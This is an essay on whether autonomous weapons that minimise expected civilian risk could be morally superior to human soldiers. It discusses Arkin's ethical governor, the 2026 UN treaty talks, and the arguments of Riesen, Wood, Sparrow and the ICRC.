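# Whether a weapon system that minimises expected risk to civilians can be morally superior to a human soldier

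## The claim, the comparison and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Armed forces want such weapons mainly because they are fast and can operate where an enemy jams radio links, but some roboticists and philosophers also see a moral case for them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A further claim, the lower-harm argument, is that a weapon is morally preferable to soldiers if it harms fewer civilians than they do. Some critics answer that machines should not kill people, however good their record. Others raise the goals objection, which is that a weapon can minimise risk well even if the goals behind the attack are bad.

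Suppose a patrol is guarding a checkpoint at dusk. A man walks towards a queue of civilian cars with something bulky under his coat, and he keeps walking when a soldier shouts. The soldiers have hardly slept for two days, a bomb killed one of their friends last week, and one of them may well shoot out of fear. Now suppose an autonomous weapon guards the same checkpoint. It has better sensors than the soldiers and no life of its own to protect, so it can hold fire while the man comes closer. If, over a thousand such evenings, the weapon shoots fewer innocent people than patrols do and lets no more bombs through, it is the morally superior guard according to the lower-harm argument.

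The comparison is with soldiers as they actually behave when tired and afraid, not as the training manual describes them. This standard is easier for the machine to meet, because it can make terrible mistakes and still make fewer than the soldiers do. The comparison also leaves out other options, such as giving a frightened patrol the machine's sensors, or putting a remote-controlled gun at the checkpoint with a rested operator far from danger. A machine that does better than the patrol may not do better than these alternatives.

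### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual definitions of autonomous weapons are based on what a weapon does, not its shape. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, it strikes when its sensor readings match a stored description of a target, such as the outline and engine heat of a tank. Anews pointed out in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that the operator therefore may not know which target the weapon will hit, or when and where. Anews adds that some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence.

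Diplomats have settled on much the same test. A group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for years, and its draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A weapon restricted to attacking tanks still meets this description. In a United Nations transcript, a speaker explains that the experts worked on the understanding that a system counts if people fix only a category of targets and the system determines which objects in that category to attack. This differs from a case in which personnel have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation.

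Read literally, the test covers even an anti-personnel mine, which "selects" whoever steps on it. One working definition in the philosophical literature therefore also requires the system to be complex enough that, even when it functions perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what or whom it will attack, and why. This excludes mines and the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles. The definition does not require the machine to have free will or to answer for its own conduct, which no existing weapon could do. The added condition matters for the lower-harm argument because, if nobody can fully foresee a weapon's individual choices, its supporters cannot vouch for each attack in advance. They have to rest their case on measured rates of harm over many attacks.

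A remotely flown drone is not an autonomous weapon so long as a pilot decides on each shot. A decision-support system, which is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human to approve, is not one either. In practice the difference can be small, because an officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds adds very little judgement of her own. She has still made the decision, though, and can be asked to explain it.

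Keeping that person has military disadvantages. A drone pilot needs a satellite or radio link, which an enemy can attack and which limits how many drones a force can fly at once. In air combat, where a few seconds may decide the outcome, human approval can come too late. These disadvantages explain much of the pressure towards autonomy. They also count against a compromise in which the weapon handles the clear cases and refers the doubtful ones to a human, because it would still need the link and the waiting time that its builders hoped to do without. It would also need a reliable way of telling which cases are doubtful.

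### Expected risk and the rules for attacks

Expected risk to civilians is the number of civilians harmed in each possible outcome, multiplied by that outcome's probability and summed. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and harm n₁, n₂ and so on civilians, the expected risk is p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + …

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the man at the checkpoint is carrying a bomb that would harm four civilians in the queue, and a 90% chance that he is a civilian. Shooting him harms one civilian if he is innocent and none if he is a bomber, so the expected risk of shooting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Holding fire harms no civilians if he is innocent and four if he is a bomber, so the expected risk of holding fire is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Because this is lower, a weapon that minimises expected risk holds fire.

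If the chance of a bomb rises to 25%, shooting comes to 0.75 and holding fire to 1.0, so the same weapon shoots, even though the man is three times as likely to be innocent as guilty. Many people who liked the first answer will dislike this one. The weapon uses the same calculation in both cases, and whether the man has done anything to make himself a target is not part of it.

Under the law of war's rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, and the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions adds that in case of doubt they must treat a person as a civilian. A weapon that only minimised expected risk to civilians could therefore break the law while harming fewer of them than a lawful weapon would. To avoid this, a designer would have to make distinction a limit on what the weapon may do, and have it minimise risk only among the options that remain.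 Distinction is also hard to apply, because in some places many civilians carry rifles, and soldiers who have surrendered or are badly wounded are no longer lawful targets even though they are still soldiers.

Proportionality applies to attacks on lawful targets that will probably also harm civilians. The expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Both are estimated before the attack, so its lawfulness under this rule doesn't depend on how many civilians it actually harms. The rule also compares two different kinds of thing. The value of destroying a bridge today depends on where the enemy's forces are, whether there is another way to stop them, and whether the chance will come again tomorrow, none of which can be learned from a count of civilians near the bridge. For a machine to apply the rule, someone has to write an objective function,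 the formula the system uses to score its options and choose among them. That formula needs a weight, the number that sets how much civilian harm counts against military gain.

Attackers must also take feasible precautions. They have to check that the target is what they think it is, choose a time and a weapon that will spare civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be a mistake. What is feasible depends partly on the risk to the attacker. A soldier who walks up to the man in the coat for a better look may be killed, while sending a machine risks only the machine, so an army with such machines might reasonably have to check more than an army without them.

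All of these rules belong to justice in the fighting (*jus in bello*), which concerns whether an army fights by permissible means. Justice of the war (*jus ad bellum*) concerns whether it may fight the war at all. An army can behave impeccably at every checkpoint in a country it had no right to invade. Expected risk to civilians measures how an army fights, so a low figure is no evidence that the army should be there. Supporters of the lower-harm argument don't usually claim that it is. But some people infer that a weapon is good because it fights more cleanly, and the goals objection is largely an objection to that inference.

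### Three meanings of "morally superior"

People who say that a machine could be morally superior to a soldier may mean different things, and much of the disagreement arises because they don't say which.

People who call the weapon morally superior may mean that it causes better outcomes, with fewer civilians killed or injured for the same military result. Evidence could in principle settle much of this claim, once people agree on which consequences count. A machine can be superior in this sense without having a conscience, just as a car with seat belts is better than one without.

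They may instead mean that the machine is a better moral agent, one that understands what killing is, acts for good reasons and can answer for what it does. This is a much stronger claim, and low casualty figures do very little to support it. A soldier who refuses to fire because he recognises a child and a machine that holds fire because a score fell below a threshold both spare the child, but only the soldier has plainly done something that deserves praise. Proving that machines are not moral agents would still leave most of the lower-harm argument intact.

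Or they may mean that deploying the machine is the better choice for the people who command it. This is a judgement about commanders and governments, who have to consider more than the machine's record at one checkpoint. They have to ask whether the weapon will behave in the next town as it did in this one, and whether having it will tempt them into attacks they would otherwise have avoided. They also have to consider the alleged responsibility gap, in which a machine kills wrongly and no person can fairly be held responsible. A commander could accept every figure in favour of the machine and still decline to use it for one of these reasons. She could also think the machine has no moral sense at all and conclude that she ought to use it because more civilians will survive.

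So the arguments do not all address the same question. Casualty data bear directly on outcomes. The objection that a machine cannot grasp the value of a life is about agency. Many who make it also conclude that nobody should deploy such a machine, but that conclusion needs a separate argument. The responsibility gap is a problem for the people who deploy the weapon. The goals objection concerns both outcomes and deployment, because it casts doubt on what should count as a better outcome and on whether commanders should be pursuing the mission.

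### Where matters stood in November 2026

Autonomous weapons are already in use outside the laboratory, though it is hard to say how widely. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, cites activists who say that drones able to strike on their own have seen some use in conflict zones but have not been widely rolled out. *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports that the ICRC is itself observing a growing use of autonomous weapons in combat. Both accounts come from organisations that want new restrictions, which is no reason to dismiss them. But individual cases are difficult to check because, as Anews notes, public information does not always establish how far a human was involved in a given attack.

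States have negotiated over these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that has 128 parties and already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 the expert group reached consensus on a set of elements for an instrument, without deciding in advance what legal form it would take. The chair of the committee preparing the treaty's next review conference credits the group with that result in a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), thought the final text fell short of the progress made during the talks but was a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

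The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without launching the negotiations on a rule book that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed. The conference decides by consensus, so any one state can block a text. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and that by half past three in the morning "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* also reports the dispute over "negotiate", citing the conference president. The experts now have two years to draft an instrument and, according to Anews, to recommend whether it should become a binding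 protocol.

Russia and the United States opposed a binding agreement, and ABC Color adds Israel. Some states argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. More than 100 wanted new law, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting. The campaign coalition's own midweek count, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, was slightly lower. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also lists European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, as backing a new protocol or open to one, so the division between states was less clear than the totals suggest.

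The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants binding rules that prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict all others. Those rules would make the machine at the checkpoint illegal, even if it shot fewer innocent people than any patrol.

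## The case that machines could harm fewer civilians than soldiers do

Ronald Arkin has argued for years that a ban of this kind would come too early. From 2006 he led a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with money from the US Army, on whether a robot could keep to the laws of war better than soldiers do. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, does not expect any machine to behave perfectly in battle. He expects it to behave better than soldiers can, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

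1. Soldiers often break the laws of war, and neither legislation nor better training has stopped them.
2. The causes are largely human. Soldiers fear for their lives, they want revenge for dead friends, and long stretches of combat wear them down.
3. A machine can lack these weaknesses. In time it can also have better sensors than a soldier and combine more information before it fires.
4. A machine could therefore follow the laws of war more closely than soldiers do, and kill fewer civilians, while still making mistakes.

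Much of this case depends on soldiers' fear of being killed. A soldier who waits until he is sure of his target may be killed first, so soldiers sometimes shoot early. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so its commander can send it closer to look or let the enemy shoot at it first. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, says that such a machine could take risks to protect civilians, which armies teach soldiers to do but some soldiers find hard in practice.

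People under stress can also fit new information to what they already believe and neglect whatever contradicts it. Arkin partly blames this "scenario fulfilment" for the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He thinks robots need not have this failing, but that may be too hopeful. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Nathan Wood accepts most of Arkin's claims for the sake of argument, but notes that machines can pick up biases from the people who train or program them.

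Replacing soldiers with robots would not remove some of the causes Arkin lists, including unclear orders, frequent changes of commander, pressure to produce a high body count and the lack of a clearly defined enemy. An army that wants a high body count can give its machines a broad definition of the enemy, and fighters without uniforms may be as hard to identify with a camera as they are for a sentry. Arkin also cites a list of reasons why armed groups kill civilians, and several of them, such as punishing a population or gaining a strategic advantage, are policies of the people in charge. He answers that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence and that nobody should build it in. That is a fair point about the machine's motives, but a commander may still have these motives himself. The argument therefore applies much better to killings by a frightened patrol at a checkpoint than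 to a massacre that somebody ordered.

### The threshold and the conditions

Arkin's test for accepting an autonomous weapon is that it follows the laws of war better than soldiers do, without doing the mission any worse. He treats this as equivalent to saving civilian lives. Better compliance would usually save lives, but not always, because the law permits some civilian harm and soldiers sometimes cause less than it permits. Arkin cites a study of the Second World War in which only 15% of the American soldiers interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though historians have since questioned how its author arrived at that figure. A machine that took every lawful shot might break the law less often than such soldiers and still kill more bystanders. To support the lower-harm argument, a test would therefore have to count dead and injured civilians as well as violations.

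Many people also want robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers. Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the army, summarises an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public. Two thirds of respondents held this view, and 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots, so the results can't be generalised to the public. If anything, such respondents are likely to be more lenient towards robots than the public is.

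Arkin (2015), in *Counterpoint*, supports autonomous weapons only under strict conditions. He would limit them to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. He would use them in high-intensity wars between states but not in counterinsurgencies, where they would meet more civilians. The weapons should, in his view, fight alongside soldiers rather than replace them, and a human should be able to override them while they operate. He supports a moratorium on developing and deploying them until researchers establish whether the humanitarian benefit is real, and would not oppose a ban if that benefit proved unachievable.

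These limits make the machine's task easier, but more so in some cases than in others. A robot guarding an empty strip of land can treat almost anyone who enters as suspicious, while one clearing rooms may have a second or two to tell a hiding family from hiding soldiers.

They also weaken the comparison with soldiers. Much of Arkin's evidence of misconduct comes from Iraq and Vietnam, where American troops fought insurgents who lived among civilians. Arkin himself says the machines are unsuited to such wars, at least for now. Soldiers may behave better on the missions he has in mind, where they meet fewer civilians and can more easily recognise the enemy. The machines would have to beat soldiers' record on those missions, which might be much better than their record in Iraq.

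### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory tried to show how a machine might keep to the rules. In 2012, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner's *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* described an "ethical governor", software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out. They took the name from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits.

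Suppose a robot aircraft finds enemy soldiers and its control software proposes an attack. The governor first turns the sensor readings and the mission's instructions into short logical statements, for example that the aircraft has identified the target, that the target is inside a permitted zone, or that a hospital is nearby. It then checks these statements against a stored list of constraints. Some are prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement (an army's orders about when its forces may fire). Others are obligations, which come only from the rules of engagement and specify the targets that the robot must attack.

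The governor considers an attack only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, there is a military need for it, and someone has assumed responsibility. It then runs through four checks:

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? If not, it holds fire, and it can move or look again to become more certain.
2. Does any prohibition apply? If so, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
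3. Does at least one obligation require the attack? If none does, the robot holds fire even though nothing forbids it to shoot.
4. Can the attack be proportionate? The governor searches through the available weapons, firing patterns and release points for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with little civilian harm. If it finds nothing acceptable, the robot does not attack.

The paper defines P as the set of all the robot's possible responses and P_unethical as the set of lethal responses that the constraints rule out. Whenever the control software proposes a response in P_unethical, the governor must replace it with a permitted response or with ∅, the null response, in which the robot does nothing.

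Unlike a weapon that only minimises expected risk to civilians, Arkin's machine puts distinction first, as the law requires. The risk-minimising weapon shot the man at the checkpoint when there was a 25% chance that he had a bomb. Arkin's governor would hold fire, since 25% is surely too low to count as identifying an enemy. Holding fire would mean a somewhat higher expected risk to civilians, but it would avoid shooting a man who is probably innocent.

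The fourth check still needs a judgement about how much civilian harm a target justifies. In an early version, the laboratory supplied this judgement in a table with five levels of military importance and four levels of civilian harm. The table allowed no civilian harm against the least important targets and a high level against the most important. The designers made up these values for the demonstration. In one simulated attack on a convoy, the governor found a bomb release point that would spare a hospital and a crowded apartment building but might kill the people in a nearby taxi. It approved the attack, which it would have refused under a stricter table.

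### What the laboratory built and tested

Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype of the governor and ran it in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. In their scenario, an unmanned aircraft detects enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it is permitted to attack. The control software generates a command to attack, as it does whenever it has identified an enemy. The governor blocks the attack because a rule prohibits attacking targets close to cultural landmarks, and the cemetery counts as one. It then passes the reason on to the human commander.

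The test shows that the software can apply a rule when the simulation supplies the relevant facts. The designers assumed that a robot could tell combatants from civilians and estimate how certain the identification was, but they acknowledged that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Many of the mistakes that kill civilians would arise in identifying people. If the robot mistakes a wedding party for a group of fighters, the governor will apply its rules correctly to false information, and it may well approve the attack if the wedding is in a permitted zone, away from any landmark. The scenario also did not compare the robot with soldiers in the same situation, so it gives no estimate of how many civilians a governor would save.

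The laboratory added a second component, the ethical adaptor, to deal with attacks that go wrong. It keeps a running score called "guilt", although Arkin and his colleagues stress that this is only a number and that the robot feels nothing. After each attack the robot estimates the harm it has actually caused to civilians, friendly forces and civilian buildings, and compares it with the harm it predicted. If the actual harm is greater by more than a set margin, the score rises by

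guilt = a(β − θ)

where β is a weighted sum of the casualties and damage, θ is a threshold that someone sets for each robot before the mission, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when the mission is more important. Criticism from a human operator can also raise the score. As it rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive, and at the maximum it can only do unarmed work such as reconnaissance. The score cannot fall again during the mission unless an operator overrides it.

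This formula has two odd features for a safeguard. First, the robot keeps its heavy weapons for longer after the same civilian deaths when its commanders consider the mission more important. If β is 60 and θ is 20, the score rises by 30 when a is 0.75, but by only 10 when a is 0.25, a value for a more important mission. Second, the comparison adds nothing to the score if the robot expected to kill two civilians and did kill two. The laboratory chose its numbers arbitrarily and said they were proof of concept only, so another designer could choose differently. But whatever the numbers, the adaptor responds only to harm that has already happened and that someone or something has noticed.

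According to the project's final report, the architecture's design, implementation and testing were complete. Arkin is more modest in his other writing, where he calls the results "baby-steps" and doesn't claim to have a system that an army could field. He had also planned for the control software to have ethical limits of its own, but in these scenarios it proposed attacking every enemy that the robot identified. He wanted to represent compassion too, but found few psychological models to build on. He argues that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war already shows compassion in effect.

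It is unclear what the army did with this work. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and get little or no feedback. He later wrote a chapter on subsequent work by several groups for a collection from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017). He described research on ethical autonomy as in its very early stages and battlefield use as "likely a decade or two away", which would mean roughly 2027 to 2037.

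### From a better weapon to a duty to use it

Arkin argues that if autonomous weapons ever outperform soldiers, there may be a moral imperative to use them. He compares them to precision-guided munitions (bombs and missiles that steer themselves to a target). According to Arkin, Human Rights Watch has said that armies have a moral imperative to use such munitions in cities. He finds it contradictory that the organisation also wants to ban autonomous weapons before anyone knows whether they would protect civilians better.

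The analogy is limited because a guided bomb is more likely than an unguided one to hit the building an officer has chosen, while an autonomous weapon chooses the building. Human Rights Watch can therefore want better aim and doubt that a machine will choose targets well without contradicting itself. Arkin has a better version of the comparison, in which a smarter cruise missile could recognise that something was wrong and decide not to strike. Such a missile might well save lives, but it could do so while a human still chose every target, so the example supports letting machines call off attacks but not, by itself, letting them start attacks.

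Bradley Strawser instead bases a duty to use drones on soldiers' own safety. His principle of unnecessary risk, from a 2010 paper, is roughly that a state should not expose its soldiers to lethal risks it can avoid. An army that is acting justly therefore ought to replace a crewed aircraft with a drone if it can do so without losing much capability. Strawser did not extend this conclusion to autonomous weapons. He considered the principle strong but open to exceptions, and he thought the objections to autonomous weapons were serious enough to override it.

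In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher Erich Riesen objects that Strawser considered only the risk of death. A drone pilot in Nevada is physically safe but may suffer depression, post-traumatic stress or guilt. She also runs what Riesen calls moral risk, the risk of becoming blameworthy for a wrongful killing. Riesen therefore extends Strawser's principle to cover psychological and moral risk. He argues that autonomous weapons would reduce all three kinds of risk because fewer people would have to decide who lives and who dies, and he sees no other feasible way to reduce them as far.

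Riesen requires only that the machine match the average performance of human-controlled systems, such as drones, in following the laws of war, whereas Arkin requires it to outperform soldiers. If the machine kills as many civilians as those systems do, Riesen favours it because of the benefit to soldiers, including pilots' better mental health, other things being equal. This makes his conclusion easier to reach, but it also means that his first argument is not really a lower-harm argument, since that benefit does not reach civilians.

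Riesen supports the point about moral risk with a thought experiment in which the American military must decide whether to bomb a house containing a terrorist leader, two other wanted men and three civilians. Either one commander decides, or a panel of four ethicists, three civilians and four commanders votes in secret. Riesen assumes that both are equally likely to decide correctly and still prefers the panel, because each person would carry less of the blame for a mistake. He thinks the badness of blame grows faster than the amount of blame one person carries. If it grew with the square of the amount, ten units of blame on one person would count as 100, while one unit on each of ten people would count as 10. He expects autonomous weapons to spread blame in the same way, away from young soldiers and towards commanders, manufacturers, governments and the bodies that set the standards.

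Sharing a decision among a panel may not reduce each member's blame. If ten people knowingly agree to a wrongful killing, it's natural to say that each is fully to blame, in which case the panel increases the total blame. The panel is also made up of humans, so if it lightens the moral burden on each decision-maker, an army can get that benefit without an autonomous weapon, at least when there is time for a vote. That counts against Riesen's claim that there is no other feasible way to get it.

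In *Fire and Forget*, Duncan MacIntosh (2021) argues that some killings in war may be morally required and yet leave the person who carries them out traumatised, or coarsened in a way that makes her more likely to do wrong later. He thinks it would be better for a machine to do this killing, because nobody would then suffer that harm. He also rejects the demand for meaningful human control. He argues that what matters is "meaningful moral control", since we would choose a good robot that would kill only those who deserve it over a bad human who would kill someone undeserving.

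MacIntosh is surely right about that choice. But he stipulates that the robot is good, and the dispute is largely about whether anyone could know this before sending it out. He also thinks that a commander should sometimes refuse in advance to reconsider an attack, because she can foresee that compassion will tempt her to call it off. That is sensible if her earlier judgement was better, but otherwise her compassion might have saved somebody. MacIntosh accepts that she should reconsider if she learns, for example, that many more people will die than she predicted.

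### Whether anyone must build the weapon now

Riesen's second argument is that robots could spare people on the other side by letting armies use non-lethal weapons more often. He reads just war theory as obliging armies to use such weapons when these can achieve the objective without unnecessary risk to their own soldiers. Non-lethal weapons seldom meet that condition at present, because trying to disable or capture an armed enemy is dangerous. A robot can be sent instead, and nothing of moral importance dies if the enemy destroys it. Riesen cites the engineer John Canning's hope for a "dream-machine" that would target weapons instead of people. With such a machine, a shopkeeper who kept a rifle for protection would lose only the rifle, whereas a nervous patrol might have shot him.

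Because of this possibility, Riesen (2022) argues in *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that there is a prima facie obligation to develop the technology, meaning one that stronger opposing reasons can defeat. He claims that his arguments give strong reasons in favour of autonomous weapons, which opponents have to outweigh, and that states should continue research and not ban the weapons now. He does not claim that armies should use them, all things considered.

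That is more careful than saying that we must build them because they would be better, which assumes that the weapon will work. A government starting a programme doesn't know whether it will. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the government sees a 30% chance of a weapon that saves 100 civilian lives a year compared with soldiers, and a 70% chance of one that kills 50 more civilians a year than soldiers do but that the army fields anyway because it is fast. The expected result is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, or five more civilian deaths a year. If someone can be relied on to keep the failed version out of service, the expected result is +30. This is why Arkin's moratorium on deployment matters so much to his case. Without it or a similar safeguard, an army persuaded by a sound argument for using a weapon that works could end up fielding one that kills more civilians.

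Arkin also wants the research done now because he thinks autonomous weapons are inevitable. He points out that missile defences and some loitering munitions already attack without a human decision on each target, and he doubts that states could enforce a ban. If he is right, it makes sense to work on governors so that the weapons do less damage. But this argument only supports adding safeguards to weapons that armies will have anyway, and doesn't give a government without autonomous weapons a reason to acquire them.

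The money and effort could instead go to systems that advise or monitor soldiers. Arkin would welcome systems that give soldiers ethical advice when they make decisions. He also suggests that a robot on patrol could watch for and report violations, and that its presence might make soldiers behave better. Such a robot would not need to be armed. If these measures prevented most killings caused by fear and anger, there would be much less harm left for an autonomous weapon to prevent. An argument for building one now should compare it with these alternatives, but neither Arkin nor Riesen does so in any detail.

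### Whether the machine would need to kill

Wood argues that the advantages claimed for these weapons would make killing unnecessary. He grants that robots will aim better than soldiers, process information faster, feel no anger and take risks to be sure of a target. To win a battle, an army has to put enemy soldiers out of action, and a shattered knee generally does that. A robot that can move closer and wait for a clean shot could aim at the legs. Killing the soldier would then cause unnecessary harm, which the principle of necessity forbids.

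Wood thinks there is also a legal problem. Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding bullets, states that it is enough to disable the enemy's men. Wood insists that an autonomous weapon is a weapon and not a kind of soldier, so these rules apply to its design. He cites a study for the ICRC which proposed that a weapon causes superfluous injury if it kills more than 25% of the people it wounds before they reach hospital, or more than 5% of those who do reach one. A machine that aimed very accurately at the head or chest would probably exceed these limits. However, the figures were only a proposal, and rifles and artillery also kill many people whom a lesser wound would have stopped, which does not make them illegal.

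Wood argues that the case for restraint is even stronger against insurgents. Because they wear no uniform, the robot is more likely to shoot a civilian by mistake, and a civilian shot in the leg is more likely to survive than one shot in the heart. Wood adds that a state that regards insurgents as criminals should try to arrest them.

It will often be hard to disable people without killing them. Wood acknowledges that a leg wound can be fatal if help is slow to arrive. A man with a bomb under his coat can still set it off after being shot in the knee. Many autonomous weapons are flying explosives, which cannot target a limb. Wood also concedes that if lethal machines fight more effectively than non-lethal ones, there is no objection to using them on grounds of necessity, provided that the extra harm is proportionate. He maintains that states would have to establish this by research and testing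 before deploying the lethal machines.

Riesen can accept much of this. He too thinks non-lethal autonomous weapons would be morally better than lethal ones, and he counts the possibility of building them as a reason against a ban. But remotely controlled machines can also use non-lethal force and have no lives to protect, as Riesen himself says. He relies on his argument about moral and psychological risk to show that autonomous machines are better than remotely controlled ones.

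Wood and Riesen therefore disagree about what should happen when nothing short of killing will work. Wood would have the robot stop and ask a human overseer for permission, which requires a working radio link and enough time. Riesen holds that, other objections aside, a lethal autonomous weapon is better than a lethal remote-controlled one, because the remote-controlled weapon requires someone to decide to kill and then live with that decision.

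## The objection that machines should not kill people, however few civilians they harm

Many opponents of autonomous weapons think that a person should make the decision to kill and live with it. They would think so even if Arkin were right and the machine at the checkpoint shot fewer innocent people than any human patrol. Some argue that a machine cannot show respect for the people it kills, others that it cannot kill for the right reasons, or that there may be nobody to hold responsible when it kills wrongly. Critics often treat these as one argument, but each needs a separate answer.

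### Respect for the person killed

The philosopher Robert Sparrow develops the argument from respect in detail in *Robots and respect* (2016). He starts from Thomas Nagel's 1972 principle that whatever we do to another person intentionally, we must aim at him "as a subject", and he should be able to see that our attitude is towards him and not just towards the situation. Nagel meant this to hold in war, so there must be a way of killing someone that satisfies it. Sparrow thinks soldiers can do this by following the rule of distinction. When a soldier asks whether the man in front of her is a combatant, she is asking whether he has a right not to be attacked. She is therefore treating him as someone who can have rights, even if she then shoots him.

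This relation seems to be missing when an autonomous weapon attacks. The weapon fires because a sensor reading matches a stored profile, and in a sense nobody has decided whether that particular person should live or die. Sparrow thinks this looks profoundly disrespectful, however good the machine is at telling soldiers from civilians. The argument covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians, so showing that the weapon kills fewer civilians cannot answer it.

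Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar argument in a 2013 report. Machines "lack morality and mortality", he wrote, and so should not have the power of life and death over humans. One answer, in Quillette's *In defence of combat robots* (2018), is that people's intuitions change if they imagine a friendly robot protecting a friendly human from an enemy. They probably do, but the robot in that example is defending someone from an attacker, which makes the killing easier to accept whether a robot or a human does it. It is also unclear why mortality matters, since a bomber pilot's mortality does little to protect the people below if their country has no air defences.

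Peter Asaro, another philosopher, presents the objection as a human duty not to give an automated process the authority to start using lethal force. He thinks a human with enough training and time to think must make an informed, considered decision each time, and must answer for it. An officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds would therefore fail Asaro's test, even though her weapon is not autonomous. He also rejects tired and frightened soldiers as the standard for judging machines. We make allowances for people who decide under duress, but he thinks we should not lower our standards for lethal decisions to match. The civilians at the checkpoint, however, have to deal with the soldiers who are actually there. Asaro would spend the research money on helping those soldiers make better decisions.

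The ICRC objects mainly to weapons that target people. Laurent Gisel, the head of its weapons unit, told AFP in November 2026 that such weapons reduce human beings to data and that a machine process then decides who lives and who dies (Head Topics, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). The heads of the ICRC and the United Nations had already called the targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" that August (The Straits Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, posted on its law and policy blog on 3 December 2026, renews the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. In an earlier post on the same blog, *The machines must not choose who dies*, the Jesuit humanitarian worker Owuamanam (2026) adds that automated force will most harm those least able to build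 or resist it.

The ICRC does not want to ban every autonomous weapon, and Gisel regards the risks of missile defences on warships as fairly limited. But a weapon that targets a tank will also kill its crew. If matching a sensor reading is a disrespectful way to pick a person for death, it is hard to see why it would be respectful when that person is inside a tank. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021) calls the ethical concerns "especially acute" when weapons target people directly, which suggests that they also arise in other cases. The ICRC has a better, practical reason for treating people differently. A tank looks much the same whatever its crew intend, while a man with a rifle may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and Gisel fears that a weapon already on its way would not detect the change.

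### Whether a shell shows any more respect

Sparrow treats the robot as the killer. He raises the main reply to his argument himself, which is that robots are not moral agents and may be better described as tools with which one person kills another. As Riesen puts it on the Blog of the APA, the machines of the near future "inherit their goals from us". The relation that matters would then be between the people killed and the officer who launched the weapon. She doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. A mine kills whoever steps on it, so when a soldier lays one, it may not yet be settled whom it will kill. If respect is possible in these cases, it should be possible when an officer launches an autonomous weapon.

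About 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, Michael Horowitz told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Horowitz oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's directive on autonomous weapons. He described missiles that switch on a seeker some distance after launch and dive at the first enemy radar they detect. No human supervises them, and they dive even if the radar is on the roof of a school.

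Sparrow notes that the comparison might only make people more uncomfortable with the older weapons. Mines are a poor example for defenders of robots because a 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines. Some European states have recently withdrawn from it for fear of Russia. Artillery shells are a better example, since few people think a gunner wrongs enemy soldiers merely because he cannot see them.

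Supporters of autonomous weapons praise them for making complex decisions without human help. But the more a machine decides, the harder it is to maintain that it merely carries out the commander's intention. Supporters can reasonably reply that the commander decides what kind of people to kill and where, while the machine chooses among targets. On that view, the commander respects her enemies only by choosing a good machine, which is less than Nagel seems to have had in mind.

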